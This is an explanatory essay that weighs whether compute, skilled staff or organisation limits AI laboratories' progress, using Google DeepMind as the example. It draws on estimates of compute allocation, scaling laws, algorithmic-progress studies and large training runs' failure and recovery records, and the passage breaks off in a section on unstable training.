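# How people and organisation limit what AI laboratories make of their compute, with DeepMind as the example

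## What stands between a stock of chips and a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or close to the best of its time. A company makes one by running a very large calculation on specialised chips. The amount of calculation a company can do is its compute, measured in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications). More compute tends to make a better model, so one might expect the company with the most chips to have the best model.

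Google has for years been among the largest owners of AI compute, but it was behind in 2020, when OpenAI, a much smaller laboratory, trained GPT-3, the largest neural network of its day. Google was ahead by late 2025 and behind again by mid-2026, during a period of more than seven months in which it released no proprietary model above its lighter Flash class, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). By November 2026 Google was competitive again, and Artificial Analysis ranked its newest model first on the firm's index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

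### The steps of a training run

The frontier training run, the computation that produces a frontier model, comes late in a long process that starts with getting chips and the electricity to run them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can rent less than $30 million worth of chips with almost no wait. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, where the project may need its own power plant, the wait is two to three years. A company in a hurry can beat these typical times, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year. So the chips a laboratory has today mostly reflect what its managers believed a year or two ago.

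The laboratory then needs training software. A single chip cannot hold a frontier model, so engineers split the model and its data across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results and stay synchronized. This software takes a long time to get right, and laboratories keep what works. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, claims in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that OpenAI built GPT-3 on an obsolete design from early 2018 mostly because its engineers had already debugged the infrastructure for it.

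Other staff meanwhile prepare the data. They gather text, code and images, throw out duplicates and junk, decide how much of each kind to train the model on, and sometimes use existing models to generate synthetic text to fill gaps.

Then the laboratory runs small experiments, because trial and error at full size would cost far too much. The compute that goes into experiments of this kind, the ones that decide how to do the final run, is research compute. What makes a small experiment informative about a large model is a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. In the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. When researchers train a series of models with more and more compute, the loss falls along a power law. On a chart with two logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, and one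 can lay a ruler along the small runs and read off the large one. Branwen uses the line that OpenAI's researchers fitted for GPT-3:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 24 hours, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would bring the loss down to 1.24. Each tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by roughly a tenth, so steady progress along the line requires multiplying the compute each time. The line doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.24 will be able to do, and Branwen, who raises the question, says he doesn't know.

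Another limitation is that a scaling law describes only one design. Suppose design A follows the line above, while design B is 5% worse at C = 1 but has a slightly steeper exponent, 0.055 (the numbers for B are invented). A has the lower loss in every experiment smaller than about 1,000 petaflop/s-days, so a team that stopped there would choose A. At a thousand times GPT-3's compute, B's loss is about 5.5% lower, and A would need more than three times the compute to match it. Laboratories therefore want near-frontier experiments, meaning test runs large enough for their results to hold at the size of the final model. These runs are expensive and occupy chips that other people in the company want. Eventually somebody has to stop testing and commit the big cluster to one design.

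The final training run then occupies that cluster for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A checking program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

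### How much compute a run delivers

Five numbers multiply together to give the size of a run:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × goodput × seconds

Training compute is the compute used in the final training run of a released model, excluding earlier experiments. Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the run achieves while it is working, and it stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. Goodput is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress that the laboratory keeps. It drops when, for example, a chip fails and the run has to restart from its last saved copy.

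In 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, deliver about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before any deduction for goodput. With goodput at 90%, the total would be 2.8 × 10²⁶. The figure before that deduction is almost exactly a thousand times GPT-3's training compute, so on Branwen's line a run of that size would end with a loss near 1.24.

If utilisation falls by half, to 20%, the same chips at the same total cost deliver only 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To recover the missing half, the laboratory has to run for another 90 days or find another 100,000 chips. Either way it needs 216 million more chip-hours, which cost about $430 million at $2 an hour (inside the $1.50 to $3 range that Epoch used for GPT-4.5). If it accepts the smaller run instead, the loss rises from 1.24 to 1.29. By the same formula, this small rise is equivalent to having 50,000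 chips instead of 100,000. The wrong choice of design in the invented example did more damage than this, and tuning the software could not have repaired it.

Utilisation of 40% is respectable. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training when they estimated the cost of two Chinese companies' training runs on the H800. This chip has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning they assumed only 5% to 20% in the body of the article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Chips spend much of that stage generating the model's attempts, and generating text leaves more of their arithmetic capacity idle than training does. So as laboratories move compute into post-training, they get fewer operations out of each chip unless their engineers can raise utilisation again.

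### Who owns the chips and who gets to use them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three quarters of Google's share is in TPUs, the chips it designs itself.

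Owning chips and using them are different things, however. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very few and rent from cloud companies, while the laboratories inside Google and Meta get only part of what their parents own. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of use, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit is the H100-equivalent: a fleet's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of one H100. (An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic of the worked example.)

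| Laboratory | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

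The order may well have changed since then. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, comes second in this table although its parent owns more chips than anyone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much of that stock DeepMind uses. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Chips take months to install, so perhaps 3.4 million were running. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models and research take 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which also serves uses such as advertising and search. Together,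 these shares come to 46% of the running chips, with a plausible range of about a third to two thirds.

Epoch acknowledges that this involves a lot of guesswork, and its range for DeepMind is wide enough that the lab could have had more compute than OpenAI or a good deal less. There is some sign that DeepMind had at least as much compute for research. In 2025 Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that consists largely of shared AI research, which is close to 90% of OpenAI's total research and development expense. Each dollar also buys Google more compute, because it makes its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin. The comparison is loose, since part of that budget line pays for staff, data and some things unrelated to AI. Still, it would be hard to argue from these figures that DeepMind was short of compute in 2025.

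Compute allocation, the way an organisation divides its chips among training, research, its own products and outside customers, continues inside the laboratory. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development and half for inference, which means running finished models for users. Anthropic leans further towards research. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, only $2.38 billion of it on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its models. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides that sum among the three.

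Epoch has estimated how OpenAI split its compute spending in 2024. The company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the research and development money. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The totals are approximate because they come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, with projections for the last quarter. To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese companies and estimated the same share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is the least certain number in the calculation.

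These are shares of spending, and the shares of actual FLOP probably differ. Experiments use chips inefficiently because people wait between runs and jobs fail and need debugging. A final run keeps the hardware busier, so it likely accounts for more than a tenth of the operations. The general picture still seems solid, and GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, fits it. Its training used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its whole development, including experiments, likely took more.

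A laboratory spends most of its research and development budget finding out what to do, and a rival that already knows could skip much of the expense. Published papers help rivals do this, as does distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The size of the budget is also a poor measure of how good the experiments were. Two laboratories with the same chips can run different experiments, interpret the results differently and end up with final designs of very different quality.

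### Three explanations

Human capital here means the skill and experience of the people who design, run and repair training. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down, such as a sense of which unusual fluctuations in the loss will pass and which will ruin the run. Organisational capacity is the ability to choose a goal, concentrate people and chips on it, and finish. It often depends on conviction, a belief in an unproven technical bet strong enough that the organisation commits most of its resources to it. Branwen quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the ideas for large neural networks already existed, and that once data and compute were there too, conviction was still missing.

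When a company has many chips but fails to match the world's best model, there are three main explanations. The compute explanation is that too few of the chips go to developing the model, because customers, products and other teams use the rest. The human-capital explanation is that too few people in the company know how to turn chips into a good model. The organisational explanation is that the company has the chips and the people but will not commit them to one large bet.

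The limits set by compute, skill and organisation are hard to separate in practice. Google's managers decide DeepMind's share of the company's chips, so a shortage of compute in the laboratory can have an organisational cause. A team that doubles utilisation has in effect doubled its chips, so what looked like a shortage of hardware was partly a shortage of skill. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute.

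## The case that compute is the limit

People who hold that compute is the limit argue that a frontier laboratory, with the staff it already has, would get further with more chips than with more people, and that a laboratory lags mostly because its models get too few chips. They don't claim that researchers are unimportant.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made the case for compute in September 2025 at a summit of the investment firm Anti Fund. In the transcript, *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit* (2025), he treats the contest for star researchers as secondary to compute and energy, which he calls "the real battle". He said that even excellent researchers "can't be productive" unless their laboratory has some multiple of its competitors' compute.

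### More ideas than chips

In March 2024 Sholto Douglas, who was then working on Gemini at Google, said he thought the whole Gemini programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute or something like that". Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, had asked him how much more effective Douglas himself would be as a researcher with ten times as many chips for experiments.

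Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, which is just five divided by ten. An elasticity compares proportional changes, and for a change this large one normally divides the logarithms:

log 5 / log 10 ≈ 0.70

If that elasticity holds at every scale, doubling the compute makes the programme about 1.6 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the compute would make it only 3.2 times as fast. Douglas's guess therefore implies that compute has a larger effect than Patel's summary of it suggests. But his estimate is an off-the-cuff guess by one engineer, who said in the same interview that he had worked mainly on inference.

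Chen explained that researchers keep long lists of ideas and that most laboratories were "somewhat compute bound" because there was always another experiment worth running. He thought that OpenAI could use three times its compute immediately and ten times within about two weeks. According to the description of another interview with him, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he has to rank 300 internal research projects in a laboratory of 500 people. In 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named compute as "the big one" when the interviewer Harry Stebbings asked him about bottlenecks. He said that his researchers need it for experiments as well as for larger models, according to Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, a transcript of the conversation.

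All three had an interest in saying so. Chen's company was raising money for data centres, and Hassabis and Douglas worked in a company where other divisions wanted the same chips. It is also easy to have more ideas than chips, since a laboratory can fill any cluster with experiments that teach it little. Chen's two weeks is an estimate of how quickly OpenAI could fill the hardware, not of what it would learn. Laboratories' spending does support the claim, however. By the estimate that Denain and Wu discuss, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

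OpenAI's hiring fits the claim too. Chen said that the research staff had grown by 20 to 30% in a year when the rest of the company doubled, and that he had ordered a hiring freeze earlier that quarter. A laboratory short of chips would behave like this, because each new researcher takes compute from the others. But Chen's own reasons were to keep standards high and avoid bureaucracy.

Douglas didn't think compute was the only limit. If it were, ten times the compute would have made work on Gemini ten times as fast. He also named taste, meaning the judgement to pick the right experiments from poor information, and he wondered why Google couldn't put thousands of its roughly 180,000 employees to work on Gemini. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher in the same interview, said that his own team, which studies what happens inside models, was short of engineers. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's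 November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026. If he is right, good ideas are again becoming scarcer than compute.

### Improvements that need scale

Hassabis also told Stebbings that a new algorithmic idea has to be tested at a reasonable scale. Douglas said that some changes that help a small model hurt a large one, and that nobody knows in advance whether a trend will hold. If this is common, a laboratory with few chips will throw away good ideas and keep bad ones.

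Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab who was also an intern at Google DeepMind, tried to find out how common it is, working with Sanderson, Foley and colleagues. He summarised the work in a guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances into compute-independent ones, which help models of every size about equally, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models a lot but do little for small models or even make them worse.

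To classify them, the team followed families of models such as GPT, BERT and LLaMA through successive generations and noted which techniques appeared only in the largest models. It took the size of each gain from published results and expressed it as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the new method reaches the same performance with half the compute. The team also tested the techniques it had the resources to test, using two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

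| Advance | What it does | Class | Gain in the literature | Measured, 50M | Measured, 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all parts of a text to each other at once, through "attention" | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Runs only part of the network for each piece of text | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Relates each piece of text to only some of the others | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
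| Multi-query attention | Saves memory, mainly when the finished model runs | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode how far apart two pieces of text are | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Fits the attention calculation to the chip's memory | Independent | 1 (but 2–4 times faster) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
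| Last three combined | | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gains. That looks too high. Gains multiply, so it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, which still gives these advances 86 to 89% on the paper's own estimates.

The experiments are weaker evidence than the literature review. The team compared two models, one about twice the size of the other, which is little evidence about models thousands of times larger. They also couldn't test the transformer or mixture of experts, where most of the gains are. Sparse and multi-query attention improved with size but never beat the plain model on the paper's measure. (The numbers for sparse attention seem slightly inconsistent, because the larger model with it ended at a lower loss than the plain one, 3.418 against 3.542, which by the paper's definition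 should give a gain of at least 1.) The three "independent" advances lost almost half their combined gain when the model doubled in size. If that continues, they are advances for small models, and a laboratory that can only run small experiments would overrate them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with an earlier estimate that training efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions the improvement came from.

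They began by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. The individual gains since the LSTM, the design language models commonly used before the transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the researchers measured a combined gain of only 7.9, because the improvements overlap. Generous allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of cutting text into pieces raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

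So they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The transformer's performance improved faster with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Restoring the transformer's older components left its rate of improvement almost unchanged, so most of the refinements since 2017 seem to help about equally at any size.

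The second scale-dependent change they identified is a correction to a rule that OpenAI's researchers published in 2020 for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. The rule gave too little compute to data, partly because OpenAI had derived it from small models. DeepMind's researchers corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The old rule works tolerably near the sizes OpenAI tested but gets worse as models grow, which is the danger Douglas described.

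Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the estimates multiply like this:

352 (LSTM to early transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's correction) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP to spend would have gained perhaps a factor of 20 from the same eleven years of inventions. These estimates are the best quantitative support for the second argument, but they rely on a long extrapolation, because the 2023 budget is about a million times the compute at which the fitted lines begin. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain. They also concede that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, and that better tuning might narrow the gap.

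*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show what follows if scale dependence is extreme. Economists commonly write capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so that doubling either one doubles C. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

With A = 100 and T = 10 (invented numbers), C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 then raises C to 400. If compute limits progress in this way, a laboratory without chips gains nothing by hiring brilliant researchers. However, the paper also suggests that causation may run the other way. Researchers may have looked for methods that suited large scale because compute was growing quickly, and if chips had been scarce they might have found methods that suited small scale.

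Data is another rival explanation. Patel and a co-author compared model designs and training data from 2019 with those of 2025 and found that better data brought most of the improvement (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). But they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats data quality and a few scale-dependent changes as the two candidates for most of the measured gain, and describes the estimates as very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. If good data is the main driver, a team could make much of its progress through careful filtering, which requires some compute but also a lot of judgement.

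Another gap in the argument is that exploiting an idea may take more compute than discovering it. The transformer's inventors didn't need a large cluster to see that it worked, though one is clearly needed to get its full benefit. Training their larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could now perform in less than a second. Sanderson and colleagues say that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments, while Josephson claims that such advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues innovations in open models and finds that their compute requirements vary. Some innovations require training a large model. Others, such as better ways of splitting work across chips, take few operations but can only be tested on many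 chips at once.

Tom Davidson, a researcher whose objection Josephson discusses, argues that laboratories can extrapolate from small runs, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed although few organisations can run experiments at frontier scale. The LSTM comparison helps his case, since Gundlach and colleagues could see the steeper slope in models of under 30 million parameters, though they already knew where to look. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small to OpenAI and out of reach for most university groups. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it supports only the more modest claim that a laboratory needs enough compute for informative mid-sized experiments, not the most compute in the world.

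### How fast techniques spread

On the compute view, inventing something gives a laboratory with few chips only a brief advantage. Rivals can copy an idea within months, while a large data centre takes one to three years to build, so the bigger laboratories will have used the idea to train models before its inventor has the hardware to exploit it fully.

Reasoning models are the usual example. They write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. It didn't publish the method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, but it had the technique to itself for only a few months. Google released an experimental reasoning version of Gemini in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and a paper explaining how it had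 trained the model, and xAI and Anthropic had reasoning models out by the end of February.

It is harder to show that the technique then favoured whoever had the most compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, offers some support. It claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from post-training and from putting more compute into reinforcement learning. So the technique kept producing gains as OpenAI put more compute into it. But the article also says that OpenAI had problems with pre-training during this time, which it has since fixed. OpenAI had about as much compute as any laboratory, so more chips apparently didn't solve those problems.

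The spread of techniques also helps small laboratories. When everyone's methods become ten times as efficient, a small laboratory can train last year's frontier model for a tenth of the cost. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models this process and predicts that developers with small budgets will catch up in the long run, provided that some improvements continue to be shared. Secrecy would slow them down, and it has increased. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports that Hassabis sees the retreat from open research as a constraint on the whole field. Secrecy would also weaken the case that compute is the limit, because an inventor who can keep an idea secret for two years has time to build a data centre.

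### Compute owned and compute allotted

Google is the obvious objection to all of this. If chips decide the race, their biggest owner should have led steadily, and it hasn't.

Defenders of the compute view reply that the objection counts all the compute the parent company owns, rather than the share allotted to the model team for experiments and training in the months before a release. By Epoch AI's central estimates, DeepMind had slightly less compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI, which owns very few chips. Douglas agreed when Patel described Google's compute as a fixed stock that the company divides among inference, cloud customers (some of them rivals), training and experiments. He added that every pre-training team has to choose between spending its share on research and scaling up the best design it already has.

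The reply is fair, and anyone comparing laboratories should use allotted compute. But it weakens the case that compute is the limit, because a shortage that Google's own managers create is at least partly organisational. The reply can also become an excuse, because whenever a rich company has a poor model, one can say that too few chips reached the team.

Even allotted compute may explain which laboratories are at the frontier better than which of them leads. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models from many developers and finds that those at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Developers also differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. The paper estimates that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft 60.5 times, although there is weak evidence that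 makers of small models score higher on this measure. Across the field, therefore, compute varies far more than efficiency. But among the five laboratories in Epoch's estimates for December 2025, the one with the most compute had only 2.8 times as much as the one with the least, and a difference in efficiency could easily outweigh that.

The compute view can be tested, because Douglas's guess implies a prediction about allotted compute. Suppose two laboratories start level and one has twice the other's allotted compute for a year. With an elasticity of 0.7, the laboratory with more compute should move about 1.6 times as fast and finish the year about seven months ahead. If it finished level or behind, and the same thing happened to other laboratories or in later years, compute would not be what separates them. The comparison should count chips rather than useful operations, since a team that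 wastes half its chips is short of skill. It should also exclude cases where the laboratory with less compute caught up through distillation or by reading the other's papers.

A single company could provide the same test by tripling its model team's chips without changing the team. If its models improved no faster over the next year or two, something other than compute was limiting the team.

Epoch's estimates are too uncertain to show whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute, so nobody can run the test on them with public figures. Companies that built very large clusters mainly for their own model teams, as xAI did with Colossus, are better cases because those teams get nearly all the compute the company owns.

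## The case that skilled people are the limit

Two teams with the same chips rarely get the same amount of training out of them. Those who see skilled people as the limit argue that a laboratory falls behind because too few of its staff can keep a huge training run going, notice problems that aren't obvious, and choose a design that will still work well at full size. Adding chips doesn't replace these skills, and it makes some of the work harder.

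### Keeping the machines running

Most frontier training runs are synchronous. The chips work through a batch of data, exchange results, and start the next batch only when all of them have finished, so one broken chip stops the whole job. Engineers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, they replace the broken machine and restart from the last checkpoint.

Meta described this in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta gives the size of the cluster as "16K" chips, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the exact number as 16,384 H100s. That is one failure about every three hours. Per chip the record looks excellent:

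16,384 chips × 1,296 hours ÷ 419 failures ≈ 50,700 chip-hours per failure

A job on a single chip would run for almost six years before the chip failed and stopped it, but a job on 100,000 chips with the same failure rate would stop about every 30 minutes.

Suppose each failure wastes 15 minutes, including the restart and the work lost since the last checkpoint. The Llama 3 cluster would lose 15 minutes in every 186, or 8%, which fits Meta's statement that it spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about half its time. At $2 per chip-hour, the lost time would cost $2.4 million a day.

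Buying more chips wouldn't help, so the engineers have to make failures rarer or recovery faster. On these assumptions, 100,000 chips do the useful work of about 51,000, while 150,000 chips, with a failure every 20 minutes, do the work of only 39,000. These figures assume that chips fail as often during a restart as during training. If they fail only during training, 100,000 chips lose a third of their work, and extra chips still help, but less and less.

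A comparison of several runs suggests that they can do both. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects failure counts from earlier runs, including Meta's OPT-175B and the open model BLOOM, both from 2022. Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give figures for later runs in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, which describes one recurring job on about 32,000 chips and the attempt to go to 100,000.

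| Run | Chips | Stops | Chip-hours per stop | Time between stops if 100,000 chips failed at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | Under 8,400 | 5 minutes |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 a week (chip failures only) | 32,000–65,000 | 19–39 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
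| Meta at full scale | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 30,000 | 18 minutes |

The fourth row assumes eight chips per server, which is usual for H100s. The rows don't all count the same events, so small differences mean little. Still, Meta's rate of stops per chip-hour fell about tenfold between OPT-175B and the 32,000-chip job. Salpekar and colleagues attribute part of the later improvement to staff who tracked down particular faults and quickly removed malfunctioning chips. Faulty computation in the chips fell from the most common cause of stops to the fourth most common.

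At 100,000 chips the rate nearly triples again, though the engineers call the 18 minutes an estimate in one passage and production data in another. New equipment may partly explain the increase. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), an account of training a family of open models, warns that a new cluster is more likely to contain faulty chips.

Recovery also slows as the cluster grows. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart took 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

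They solved this by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand chips. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data, and the groups combine their results after every step. When a chip fails, only its group restarts. Rejoining is tricky because the other groups have changed the model in the meantime. The returning group therefore copies the current version directly from the others while they work on the next step, and it contributes zero to that step's combined update. All groups then finish the step with the same model.

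This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent usefully to 80%. The same chips therefore did 1.8 times as much training, as if Meta had added 80,000 more. It is less certain that the method preserves the model's quality, because the engineers extrapolated this from experiments on 256 chips.

Google had described a similar improvement about seven months earlier, in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Its engineers trained the model on several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, in different data centres. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Previously, each failure would have delayed training by 10 minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. After a pause of tens of seconds, the new software continued training without the affected group of chips, at about 97% of full speed.

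The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, and about half of the remainder went on these pauses. That comes to two minutes an hour, or four interruptions of 30 seconds each. Under the old system, four interruptions would have taken at least 40 minutes. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats, mostly because engineers had gone back to fix something in the model. Excluding these repeats, goodput was nearer 89%.

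### Chips that give wrong answers

Occasionally a chip keeps running but gives a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is harder to notice than a failure that stops the job. In *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first Gemini models, Google expected it to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six of the stops in Llama 3's training to it, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

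On Meta's 32,000-chip job, 37 stops came from corrupted or invalid numbers, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server had held that part of the model and found the fault there.

Google found a quicker way, using software that immediately repeats a step whenever the training statistics look suspicious and compares the results from each chip. If they differ, a chip is faulty, and the system usually finds it within minutes. In the Gemini 2.5 run, the software repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those contained real corruption, which is about one in every 6,700 steps of the run.

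Testing a machine with repeated runs requires that the same calculation always gives exactly the same answer. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists strict repeatability among the requirements for Google's machines. GPU training isn't normally repeatable in this way, so Meta's engineers had to switch off several speed optimisations before they could test a server with repeated runs. Google's quick repair in 2025 therefore depended on decisions its hardware and software designers had made years earlier.

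Human skill is easy to overlook here because so much of it ends up in software. Of the 419 unexpected stops in Llama 3's training run, only three needed significant manual work. This suggests that a laboratory no longer needs experts during the run, but Meta did need them earlier, to write the software that handled the other 416. Both points affect how long an advantage in skill lasts, which is discussed later.

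### Unstable training

Training can go wrong even when all the machines work. The loss normally falls slowly with small fluctuations, but it can jump within a few steps, which engineers call a loss spike. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. If the numbers inside the network have become too large, an ordinary adjustment can overshoot and make the next one worse. Many spikes disappear on their own, but after others the loss never recovers and any further training is wasted.

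Google's engineers saw about 20 spikes in the training loss when they trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in 2022. The smaller versions of the model had none, so the engineers couldn't use them to study the problem. After each spike, they went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before it and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. This worked, though nobody could fully explain why. A spike seemed to need a particular combination of data and model state, because the same batches caused no spike when the engineers fed them to the model from an earlier checkpoint.

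Meta's much smaller team had more trouble training OPT-175B, and it published its on-duty engineers' log of what went wrong. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried switching to a different training algorithm mid-run, without success.

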